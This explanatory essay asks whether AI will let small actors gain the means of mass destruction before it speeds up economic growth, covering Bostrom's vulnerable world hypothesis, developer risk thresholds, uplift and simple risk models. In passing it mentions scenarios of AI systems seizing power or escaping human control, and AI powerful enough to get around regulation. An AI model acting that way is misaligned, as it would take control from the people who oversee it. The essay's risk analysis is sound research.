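# Will the means of mass destruction spread to small actors before AI speeds up economic growth?

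## What the question asks and how its terms can be read

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that explain science, plan projects and write software may give individuals and small groups the know-how to cause destruction on a scale that only states have managed so far. The same systems may make economies grow clearly faster than they do now. People mostly discuss these two possibilities separately. A forecast of which will happen first depends heavily on how the terms are defined: who counts as a small group, how much destruction counts as mass destruction, what it takes to have the know-how, and how much faster growth has to get.

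By a given date, such as the end of 2035, small actors may have gained the means of mass destruction before growth sped up, growth may have sped up first, or neither may have happened. A probability that small actors gain the ability first therefore means little without a date, and how it reads also depends on the probability of "neither". Suppose someone gives 10% to small actors gaining it first by the end of 2035, 5% to growth speeding up first and 85% to neither. This forecast gives small actors a low probability of being first by that date, but it also implies two-to-one odds that they were first if either event has happened by then.

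AI has to be the main cause of the faster economic growth, but small actors can gain the means of mass destruction in any way, whether through cheaper laboratory equipment, a leaked document or a chatbot. Growth is also easier to observe. Statistical offices measure it every quarter, while no office counts the people who could carry out a massacre, so small actors could have the ability for years before anybody noticed.

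In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo raised a similar question, arguing that economic growth is a late signal of what AI can do. Kokotajlo was mainly concerned with when people lose the power to prevent an AI catastrophe, and listed the spread of destructive tools to humans as one of nine scenarios.

### Why the order matters

If economic growth speeds up before small actors can cause mass destruction, governments will have more to spend on hospitals, vaccines and police work when the danger arrives, and the technology behind the growth may also be useful for defence. Everyone would also have had several years of visible economic upheaval as a warning that AI had become powerful. If small actors gain the destructive ability first, the world will face the danger with roughly the budgets, laws and defences it has today.

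The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the order of inventions matters, even if people will eventually invent every possible technology. It helps if protective technologies arrive before the dangers they protect against, or at least not long after. His examples of protection include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programmes. He advises slowing the dangerous work relative to the protective work.

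Growth is only a rough stand-in for protection, though. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), points out that much of safety is a public good, which markets currently undersupply. A country could double its income and spend none of the gain on outbreak monitoring. Faster research could also bring dangerous inventions sooner, along with useful ones. Some weapons may never have an adequate defence (Bostrom suggests nuclear weapons as a possible case), and for those, growth coming first would provide little more than extra time. It is still better news if growth comes first than if the means of destruction spread first, but how much better depends on what people do in the time between.

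### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In his best-known example, Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Physicists learned only later that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce.

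Bostrom considers what Szilard and the governments of his time could have tried. Szilard could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If governments banned university physics, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess right. Confiscating the materials would be almost hopeless because metal and glass are everywhere. In the milder version, many cities burn and a police state raids homes for batteries. In the harsher version, factions fight civil wars with home-made bombs until nobody can find the parts to make more.

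The vulnerable world hypothesis, which comes from this thought experiment, is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Today's world is in that condition, which has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. No authority can reliably solve problems that need all countries to act together. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

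"Easy nukes" is what Bostrom labels a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. (The rest of the typology covers states with a reason to strike first, small harms that add up, and accidents, none of which turns on what small actors can do.)

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. If *n* people are able to cause mass destruction, and one in a million of them belongs to the residual regardless of skill, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − e^(−*n*/1,000,000). That chance is about 1% for 10,000 people, 50% for 700,000 and 95% for three million. *Widespread access* here means that so many small actors are able to cause mass destruction that an attack becomes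 likely even though very few want one. The assumption about skill is doubtful, because people bent on mass murder may be worse than average at long, patient projects, or they may be more likely than others to acquire the skill.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, although an organisation like al-Qaeda in 2001, or the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in 1995, would be a much greater threat than it was. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, since one success anywhere would end it.

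Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from such technologies by perhaps only 5% or 10%. A technology that lets an average person kill a million people might about as easily let that person kill a hundred million, or everyone. Over most of that range, the remaining half of the residual would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

None of this shows that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom leaves it open, but holds that nobody should be at all confident that it is false. The worry is older than his paper. LessWrong's entry on the hypothesis cites a 1945 speech in which Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society must destroy itself. Nielsen pairs the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that technology will ever make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if policing and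 world government stay as weak as they are. In such a world, small actors might never be able to bring down civilisation. If the question is about destruction on that scale, then either AI would speed up growth first or neither event would happen.

Common sense is a poor guide to whether an easy recipe for mass destruction exists. Nielsen describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each under a thin protective crust. Its inhabitants would hardly ever have seen a fire, and until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, they would find it absurd that a spark and a little oxygen could burn up whole landscapes. Once they had learned it, anyone could start such a fire. Nielsen also observes that whether such a recipe exists depends on more than physics. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on its hosts' immune systems, so better defences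 can take away an ability that small actors once had.

### Who counts as an actor

The answer to "When will actors be able to cause mass destruction?" depends on who counts as an actor. Similarly, the date when people became able to sail across the Atlantic differs by centuries depending on whether "people" means a king's fleet, a lone expert, or a beginner in a borrowed boat.

| Class of actor | Who belongs to it | At sea |
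|---|---|---|
| State | A government with its own programme | A navy |
| Funded organisation | A group with millions of dollars and trained staff | A sponsored racing syndicate |
| Expert team | A few trained people with modest money | Experienced friends who share a boat |
| Lone specialist | One person with rare training | A solo ocean racer |
| Science graduate | A person with general technical education | Somebody who has passed a sailing course |
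| Anyone | A person with no relevant training | Somebody who has never been aboard |

If the question includes states, the means of mass destruction came first. The United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and at the peak of the Cold War the world held about 70,000 nuclear warheads. AI barely existed then and had no comparable effect on growth. When Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe while none could speed up world growth, the claim rested on counting actors as large as states. It is a fair objection to the assumption that the power to speed up growth must come before the power to destroy, but it has little bearing on small actors. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom knows of no non-state group that has ever had one.

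A *small actor* is therefore an individual or group outside any state programme, which covers every row of the table except the top one. That range is still very wide, and AI developers have divided it further in their safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for AI that would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Another threshold concerns AI that would help a well-resourced team develop novel weapons. The team would have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading universities, and the AI would take the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom perhaps a few hundred exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly separates "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who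 copy known threats, from "experts", who might develop new ones. An expert team with little money is a natural concern, but it fits none of these descriptions well.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that the developers' biological thresholds mostly depend on whether a model would greatly help people with little scientific training, beyond what other sources already offer them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy warned that AI of this kind could greatly increase how many actors can do such damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. By the calculation above, a group of 500 specialists has a 0.05% chance of including anyone from a one-in-a-million residual, while the many millions of science graduates would almost certainly include several. An advance that helps every graduate is therefore quite a different event from one that helps only specialists,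 even if the weapon is the same.

### How much destruction

For most purposes, it is enough to consider two scales of destruction, 100,000 deaths and the collapse of civilisation. Published thresholds fall at various points between them.

OpenAI defines severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or thousands of people killed or gravely injured, which is well below 100,000 deaths. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is well above that number: an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. "Collapse of civilisation" has no agreed measure. The closest is Bostrom's definition of devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A world that had lost 15% of its people might still have working governments, so this definition is best read as the minimum that could count as collapse.

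Killing fifteen per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, would take some 12,000 attacks that each killed 100,000. A weapon at the lower scale could therefore bring down civilisation only if very many people used it, as in "easy nukes", whereas a pathogen that spreads by itself might need only one user. Biology therefore matters much more at the upper scale than its record so far would suggest, and a forecast about "mass destruction" is nearly useless unless its author says which scale is meant.

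### What it takes to have the ability

"Able" is the most ambiguous word in the question. Suppose Anna, who has never sailed, wonders whether she is able to cross the Atlantic. She could mean at least four things.

*The knowledge exists.* Libraries hold pilot books, weather tables and memoirs by people who have made the crossing. In this sense, everyone has been able to cross for a very long time. This sense is too weak to be useful, because it would count many people as able to do things they plainly cannot do.

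*An AI could supply it.* An existing AI system could take Anna's boat, budget and dates, produce a sound plan, and then answer her questions along the way. This is more useful than the library because the system picks out what she needs and corrects her mistakes. But this reading covers only what the AI can do, and Anna may not have access to it.

*Anna can reach that AI.* The best system may be open only to approved customers, or may refuse questions of this sort from the public. Refusals offer little protection if the system is an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, since followed by version 5.2, could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It gave direct access only to vetted people and organisations, so most people who might misuse the model could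 not reach it, at least not directly.

*Anna would succeed if she tried.* This requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, Anna must be able to reef a sail in the dark and tell from the feel of the boat that something is about to break. She also needs money, a boat and months of free time, and has to keep going after things go wrong.

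Later sections use two of these senses. A small actor has *weak ability* if an AI system that the actor can obtain would give a sound plan if asked. The actor has *strong ability* if a serious attempt, lasting a year and using ordinary resources, would have at least a one in ten chance of success. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but it should be well above one in ten thousand, which is too small a chance to count as an ability, and below near-certainty, which an attacker doesn't need.

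Most of the disagreement is about how soon strong ability would follow weak ability. People who think small actors mainly lack information expect it to follow soon, while those who think they mainly lack hands-on skill expect a long delay, perhaps until machines can also do the manual work.

Researchers usually report AI's contribution as *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone. Developers define their thresholds by a similar comparison. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's, for novel weapons, is roughly the best AI models of 2023. These comparisons can also mislead, because uplift measures improvement rather than ability. If AI triples Anna's chance of a crossing from 0.1% to 0.3%, the uplift is large, but she will still almost certainly fail. Raising an experienced coastal sailor's chance from 8% to 12% is a modest uplift,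 but it takes that sailor over the line.

A developer can also announce that a model has reached some threshold without anyone having shown what the model lets people do. In 2026, based on test results and expert judgement, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level of its framework. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for deciding when to add safeguards, but it is much weaker as evidence that outsiders now have strong ability, and a forecaster should not treat such an announcement as showing that they do.

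### Ability without attack

Most actors that could cause mass destruction never do. Several states have had the means to destroy cities for generations, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The event in question is the spread of the ability to cause mass destruction. An attack would prove that somebody had this ability, but it can exist for years without an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* likewise divides bioterrorism into separate stages, using a six-parameter model. To estimate the risk, one would want to know how many people are in a position to try, what share of them try, and what share of those succeed. Better AI advice could raise the share who succeed and might tempt a few more people to try, but it would not affect the many who have no wish to.

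The absence of attacks is fair evidence against widespread access to strong ability, but very poor evidence against a few people having it. If 1,000 people have strong ability and one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the 1,000 wants to attack. We would then expect decades of peace whether or not those 1,000 people existed. If ten million people had strong ability, about ten of them would belong to the residual, and a long peace would start to look odd. The one-in-a-million figure is Bostrom's guess and nobody has measured it, which weakens even the evidence against widespread access.

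### What counts as faster growth

Growth also has a mild and a strong reading, though it looks like the easy half of the question because economists publish growth figures to a decimal place.

In this report, *mild acceleration* means that US real (inflation-adjusted) output grows by at least 3.5% a year, averaged over five years, with AI as the main cause. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the five-year average at 2.4% in 2025 and gives typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. A rate of 3.5% would be a clear break from recent experience, but the American economy also grew fast after the Second World War, so the definition requires AI to be the main cause. The median economist in the paper's survey expected 3.5% growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

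*Strong acceleration* means that world output doubles within four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the four-year doubling as part of a test for what AI researchers call a slow takeoff. As AI Impacts words it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far outside anything in modern economic history. Kokotajlo used a lower threshold. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay, he explained that accelerating world growth meant raising it to something like 9% a year or more, which would double output in eight years. That threshold falls between the mild and strong ones, somewhat nearer the mild one.

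Using a five-year average makes it less likely that one good year will be mistaken for a lasting acceleration, but it also delays recognition of a real one. If growth jumps from 2.4% to 5% and stays there, the average is still only 3.44% after two years and crosses the threshold in the third. If growth jumps to 4% instead, crossing takes four years. So if small actors appear to get the means of mass destruction two years before growth speeds up on this measure, the two may have happened at about the same time.

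The source of the growth also matters. AI can raise output because people use it, as when a law firm handles more cases with the same staff or a laboratory finds a drug sooner. It can also raise output because companies build data centres. National accounts count construction and equipment as output in the year of the investment, even if the equipment never proves useful. (Imported chips largely cancel out, since statisticians subtract imports.) Spending on data centres is limited as a source of growth because it adds to the growth rate only while it keeps rising. To lift growth from 2.4% to 3.5% by itself for five years in a $30 trillion economy, annual domestic spending on data centres would have to rise by about $330 billion each year, reaching about $1.65 trillion above its starting level in the fifth year.

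A boom in building data centers could still push growth over the mild threshold, perhaps together with some gains from using AI, and on a loose reading AI would then be the main cause. A stricter reading counts only growth from AI's use. This reading fits the reason for asking the question, because data centers don't help a country detect an outbreak or treat its victims unless someone uses them for that.

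Adopting AI takes time, which can distort the comparison between the two halves of the question. Karger and colleagues told the people they surveyed that their scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might hold back its adoption. Growth can be measured only after AI has been adopted, whereas an actor has weak ability as soon as a suitable AI is within reach. Comparing weak ability with measured growth therefore tends to show the means of destruction spreading first, whatever the facts about AI. It is fairer to compare weak ability with AI that *could* transform the economy if everyone used it wherever it was profitable, which is close to how the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Kokotajlo quotes, defines transformative AI. Measured growth is better compared with strong ability, since both require people to have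 overcome the obstacles between a good plan and a result.

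## Arguments about which would come first

People argued about which would come first long before there was much evidence. Most of them were asking a related question, whether AI would escape human control before or after it showed up in the growth figures. Much of their reasoning also applies to small actors, but some of it fails once states and AI systems acting on their own are excluded.

### Why the means of destruction might spread first

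Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* starts from the claim that better AI would cause faster growth, rather than result from it. He considers whether space mining, fusion power or 3D printing could speed up the world economy within twenty years instead, and finds them all unlikely to. Growth would therefore rise some time after AI gained certain capabilities. The point at which people can no longer prevent an AI catastrophe, his main concern, would also follow from AI capabilities, but after a separate delay.

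The same reasoning works for small actors. Suppose AI becomes good enough to raise growth in year *G*, and growth rises *g* years later. Suppose also that AI becomes good enough to give a small actor strong ability in year *D*, and some actor has that ability *d* years later. Small actors come first if *D* + *d* is less than *G* + *g*. For example, if AI good enough to raise growth arrives in 2029 and businesses need six years to put it to use, growth speeds up in 2035. AI good enough for an attacker could arrive as late as 2032, and small actors would still be first if they needed only two years to use it.

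Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two dates to coincide has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar. He adds that variance and uncertainty favor his view. They do support the claim that the dates will differ, but by themselves they give no reason to expect destruction before growth, and he says that growth could speed up at the same time or years earlier. An argument that destruction will come first also needs reasons to think that growth has the longer delay.

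One reason the means of mass destruction might spread before AI speeds up growth is that new AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI can't take over millions of jobs until it costs less than the people who do them, whereas a political faction, in Kokotajlo's example, might get what it wants from a single system that costs a million dollars a day. At first, only the richest small actors could pay that. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality has dropped about tenfold a year. At that rate, the million-dollar system would cost $1,000 a day after three years. That is still more than most workers earn, but a funded organisation could afford it for a year. There may therefore be a period in which AI is cheap enough for a determined group to use but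 too expensive to transform the economy.

Growth also requires building things. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and chip plants, and win customers from established firms that paid off their own factories long ago. Kokotajlo expects this to take several years. He also discusses a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky suggests that regulation could keep AI from transforming the economy until the AI is powerful enough to get around it. Research might also speed up so much that by the time one generation of inventions has raised growth, laboratories have produced several better ones, at least one of them dangerous.

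These arguments all rely on a difference between an average and an extreme. Growth depends on what most of the economy does, so a few brilliant early adopters barely affect it, whereas an attack needs only one success, however many other plots fail. This is a strong consideration, but it applies most directly to attacks, and the question here is when the ability to carry them out spreads. If it's enough for a few small actors to have strong ability, only the best-placed ones matter, and the argument holds. Widespread access is different because, by the calculation in the previous section, the ability would have to reach hundreds of thousands of people or more. That is also a kind of mass adoption, even if downloading a model is much quicker than building a factory.

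Other parts of Kokotajlo's case are weaker when applied only to small actors. He points out that having several scenarios makes it likelier that at least one happens before growth speeds up. But most of his scenarios are about AI systems seizing power, companies or governments misusing AI, or persuasion tools ruining public debate. Only the scenarios in which destructive tools proliferate are about small actors, so the others don't add to the probability here. In one scenario, rival superpowers hoard their best AI, and growth stays low because the technology is not for sale. That would also keep it away from small actors.

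The dozens of actors he says could already cause an existential catastrophe are states, so his remark supports only the point that destroying a great deal takes far less effort than raising the growth of a whole economy. The United States built the atomic bomb for well under 1% of its output in any one year. But the comparison doesn't show how small the effort can get. States have had nuclear weapons for eighty years without small groups gaining the same ability, which shows that a destructive technology can stay out of their reach for generations.

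Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet on the graph he uses, world output was still following the trend it had been on since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. One commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied with a long-run series in which the world grew by 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.18% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.41% between 1700 and 1820. These figures appear to be based on population counts, a common stand-in for output that far back, and they show growth already speeding up during the conquests. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth will presumably accelerate there first. Even if the precedent holds, it concerns empires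 rather than small actors. Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years with a small force, but he claimed it for a crown and had large local armies on his side.

### Why growth might come first, or at the same time

Christiano expects the effects of AI to build up gradually. He argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that is already very useful. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worth someone's while to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Investors don't ignore opportunities like that for long, so the economy should show large effects before any AI reaches the most extreme capabilities.

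In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question in a chat that they later published. Christiano predicted that revenue from AI coding assistants would start small and then roughly double every year, and thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. He argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should be appearing out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the catastrophe. He argued that some processes have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, for example, the reaction dies down if each neutron yields 0.999 new ones on average, but grows exponentially if each yields 1.001.

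Yudkowsky's other objection matters more for small actors, and it does not depend on a sudden jump in intelligence. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so cutting the day to an hour would do nothing for the economy. In another of his examples, a company whose AI could end the world might also use it to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators were ready to approve the car. Christiano replied that there is plenty of room to grow in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and that although some places may refuse to build such things, it would be odd if the whole world did. His reply is good for strong acceleration, which depends on world output, but weaker for mild acceleration, which depends on the United States alone, because the United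 States could be one of the places that refuse.

One commenter on the LessWrong essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* proposed a simple model for calculating how gradually economic growth would speed up. In the model, AI can do anything a person can, total output is human output plus AI output, human output stays constant, and AI output triples every year.

| AI output at the start of the year, as a share of human output | Growth in total output over that year |
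|---|---|
| 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3.7% | 7% |
| 11% | 20% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four of these years, then doubles in the fifth. By Christiano's test, this is very nearly a slow takeoff. It would still seem extremely fast to anyone living through it, because growth would go from unremarkable to unprecedented in about three years.

The model poses a problem for the view that growth comes first. In the top row, AI can already do anything a person can do, including the work of a first-rate scientific adviser, but there isn't enough of it to matter much to the economy. Growth depends on how much work AI does in total, while a small actor needs only a little of that work, if it can get hold of it. If ordinary growth adds 2% a year, the five-year average passes 3.5% only during the second row. Weak ability could therefore come a year or two before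 even mild acceleration if everything goes as smoothly as Christiano expects.

AI gets good at some tasks years before others, rather than becoming a perfect substitute for people all at once, and this makes growth more likely to come first. A firm will pay for a system that does 60% of a job well and have its staff do the rest, but a partly built weapon harms nobody. Suppose a weapons project has ten independent steps, all of which have to succeed. If the actor has a 50% chance at each step, the whole project has a 0.1% chance of success. That rises to 3% if the chance at each step is 70%, about 11% if it is 80%, and about 35% if it is 90%. Strong ability, as defined earlier, would arrive only when the chance at each step was close to 80%. Long before then, businesses would be using the same AI for whichever tasks it could already do.

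The example also shows why steady progress does not guarantee safety. As the chance of success at each step rises evenly from 50% to 90%, the chance of finishing the project grows several hundredfold, and much of the danger arrives near the end. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a terrorist attack that kills 3,000 people with four big planes need not follow one that killed 100 with a small plane a year earlier. Christiano's case for smoothness concerns what AI can do and what people pay for it, so someone can accept all of it and still expect the risk from small actors to be large, and to rise quickly once it starts to rise.

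A related argument for growth first is that honest users want the same skills as attackers, and there are far more of them. An AI that could help a beginner through a difficult laboratory project would be worth a great deal to universities, hospitals and drug companies, so developers would sell it to them first, or at least at the same time. Christiano makes this point more generally, saying that AI for general problem-solving and AI for everyday commercial uses are "all the same stuff". The argument is probably right, but it shows only that honest sales come first, and a measurable rise in growth would take much more than that. By the same arithmetic as for data centres, even mild acceleration would take more than three new products worth $100 billion each, every year for five years. Biological research is a small part of any economy, so AI could transform it completely, for good and ill,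 without much effect on the national accounts.

Defence may improve as wealth grows, which would delay the day when small actors have the ability, but only if growth is already under way, so this isn't a reason to expect growth first. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, including new weapons of mass destruction as well as great abundance. Progress would be fastest where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computational biology, and slower where researchers need expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. This is a reason to doubt that defence would keep up, because a new treatment has to pass trials in people before it protects anyone, while an attacker has to do practical work but doesn't have to show that the result is safe.

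### Would slow adoption delay growth more than misuse?

Some researchers expect AI to change the economy slowly however good it becomes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that in fields where safety is critical, adoption lags decades behind invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want such bottlenecks studied and fixed, for instance by testing more drugs in simulation.

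Kapoor and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, expect very capable AI to exist for years without much effect on growth, though their overall outlook is very different from his. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that go beyond making models well-behaved and keeping them out of the wrong hands. If growth stays slow while such models are widely available, small actors would gain weak ability first.

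Strong ability is different, because attackers face obstacles too. Some of these also hold back businesses, and others are much worse for attackers.

| Obstacle | Effect on economic growth | Effect on a small actor |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, liability, professional rules | Can delay a product for years | Small, apart from controls on dangerous materials |
| Reorganising work | Slows most firms | Small for one person, larger for a group |
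| Factories, electricity, chips | Limit how fast output can rise | Small |
| Lack of practical skill | Firms can hire or train people | Often severe, since the actor can't recruit openly |
| Need for secrecy | Almost none | Slows buying, testing and asking for help |
| Safeguards in AI models | A minor nuisance | Serious for closed models, slight for open-weight ones |

The factors in the top three rows delay growth far more than misuse, and those in the bottom three delay misuse far more than growth. Whether slow adoption favours the attacker depends on which group has the larger effect, and that differs by technology. AI can do most of the skilled practical work of a cyberattack itself, on a computer, so the bottom three factors matter less there. They matter more in biology, where somebody has to do the work by hand, in secret, with no colleague to point out mistakes.

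Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to check and how it performs on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A serious plot is a long, messy project in which mistakes may not show for months, so it resembles open-ended research more than it resembles an easily checked task. If AI is bad at that kind of work, it will help attackers less than they hope, as it does firms. This weakness may not last, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Once AI gets good at such projects, companies will have to change how they work to benefit from it, while a lone attacker will have much less to change.

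Slow adoption seems to delay growth much more than it delays weak ability. It could delay strong ability in biology either more or less than growth.

### Is the destructive power of small groups rising at all?

All this assumes that the means of mass destruction are becoming easier for small actors to get. The economist Robin Hanson doubts it. In his 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's paper proposing that hypothesis, he says many people in technology believe it is getting easier for small groups to do damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

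Hanson added a remark by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also added one by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at the military historian Trevor Dupuy's index of how many people different weapons could kill in theory. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

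The security expert Bruce Schneier takes the opposite view in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017). He grants that the world has improved in most ways over the centuries, but argues that technology lets a single attacker or a small group do more damage as guns and malware become more harmful and explosions get bigger. These examples are plausible, but they are not the data series that Hanson asked for.

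Hanson's challenge is fair and should lower confidence in a steady historical trend, but it is less useful for predicting what happens next. Lethality per dollar is a sensible measure for rifles and bombs, where killing more people takes more ammunition or more bombs, but a poor one for a pathogen or a computer worm, which can spread with no further spending by the attacker. One commenter on Hanson's post objected that thieves don't pay what it cost to develop the weapons they steal. Similarly, anyone can download an open-weight model for free, however much the developer spent on training it. A flat line up to 2018 also couldn't have reflected the effect of AI that can guide a beginner through a scientific project, because no such system existed then.

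Data on deaths over time are also flawed because they miss everyone who could have attacked but didn't. A better series would track how many people, how much money and how many months a small group would need to cause a fixed amount of destruction. Nobody has such a series, and two attempts to describe the trend show how much is missing without it.

The first argument starts from Yudkowsky's half-joking "Moore's law of mad science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. *open problems in the law of mad science*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates it as a drop of *x* points every *y* years and calls it vague and imprecise. The post asks what *x* and *y* depend on, and offers economic growth as a guess. If that is right, growth would itself bring the danger closer, which would weaken the hope that getting rich first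 makes the world safer.

If the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world is 160 today, Yudkowsky's law, taken literally, implies that it would fall to 145 in 22.5 years. On the usual scale, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160, and about one in 740 has an IQ above 145. The number of people clever enough to destroy the world would therefore rise from about 250,000 to nearly 11 million, doubling roughly every four years. But nobody knows whether the minimum today is 145, 160 or some level that no human has reached, and the forecast depends almost entirely on this. The law also treats intelligence as the only obstacle, but a brilliant person who lacks a laboratory, practice and patience doesn't have strong ability.

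Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, modeled the trend mathematically. If each agent (a person or group with access to a dangerous technology) has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe from *n* agents over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). With 100 agents and a *p* of one in 100,000, that is about 10% over a century and 95% over 3,000 years. They then assumed that the number of agents grows exponentially, because falling prices give more people access to the technology. In their main example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 1.4% to almost 99% in ten years. They called this the "dangerous decade" and thought it could begin as early as the 2020s.

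The risk can plausibly go from negligible to overwhelming quite suddenly if the number of dangerous agents keeps multiplying, but the draft's example makes this happen too fast. The draft describes the agents as doubling every two years, but its formula multiplies them by 2.7 every two years. It also multiplies the number of agents at the end of the period by all the years so far, as if every agent had been there from the start. If the agents double every two years and each is counted only from the year it appears, the same rise in risk takes about 16 years instead of ten.

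A more serious weakness is that nobody has measured *p*. Shovelain and Turchin leave motives aside and assume that anyone with access has some small chance of using the technology dangerously. So *p* has to combine the chances that an agent wants a catastrophe, seriously attempts one and succeeds. They use computer viruses as an example. By their figures, the number of viruses grew a thousandfold in the 1980s, and by the 2010s a million pieces of malware were appearing every day. There was no global catastrophe, so either *p* was tiny for malware or it fell as the number of agents rose, perhaps because defences improved and the newcomers mostly wanted money.

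One possibility in the model is that smaller catastrophes come before larger ones and halt technological progress. An attack that killed 100,000 people, for example, might lead governments to restrict both AI and biology, which would delay the means of ending civilisation and quite possibly faster growth too.

Making *p* ten times smaller moves Shovelain and Turchin's curve by about five years. They find it reassuring that the starting assumptions matter so little, but five years is a lot when the question is which of two things happens first. With a true two-year doubling, the shift is nearly seven years. At that rate, if *p* is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, which seems modest for a number that nobody has measured, the dangerous period could begin at any point in a span of about 27 years.

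## What past attacks and plots show about small groups

No small actor has come close to killing 100,000 people. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001, in the deadliest attack by a small actor. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a count cited in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

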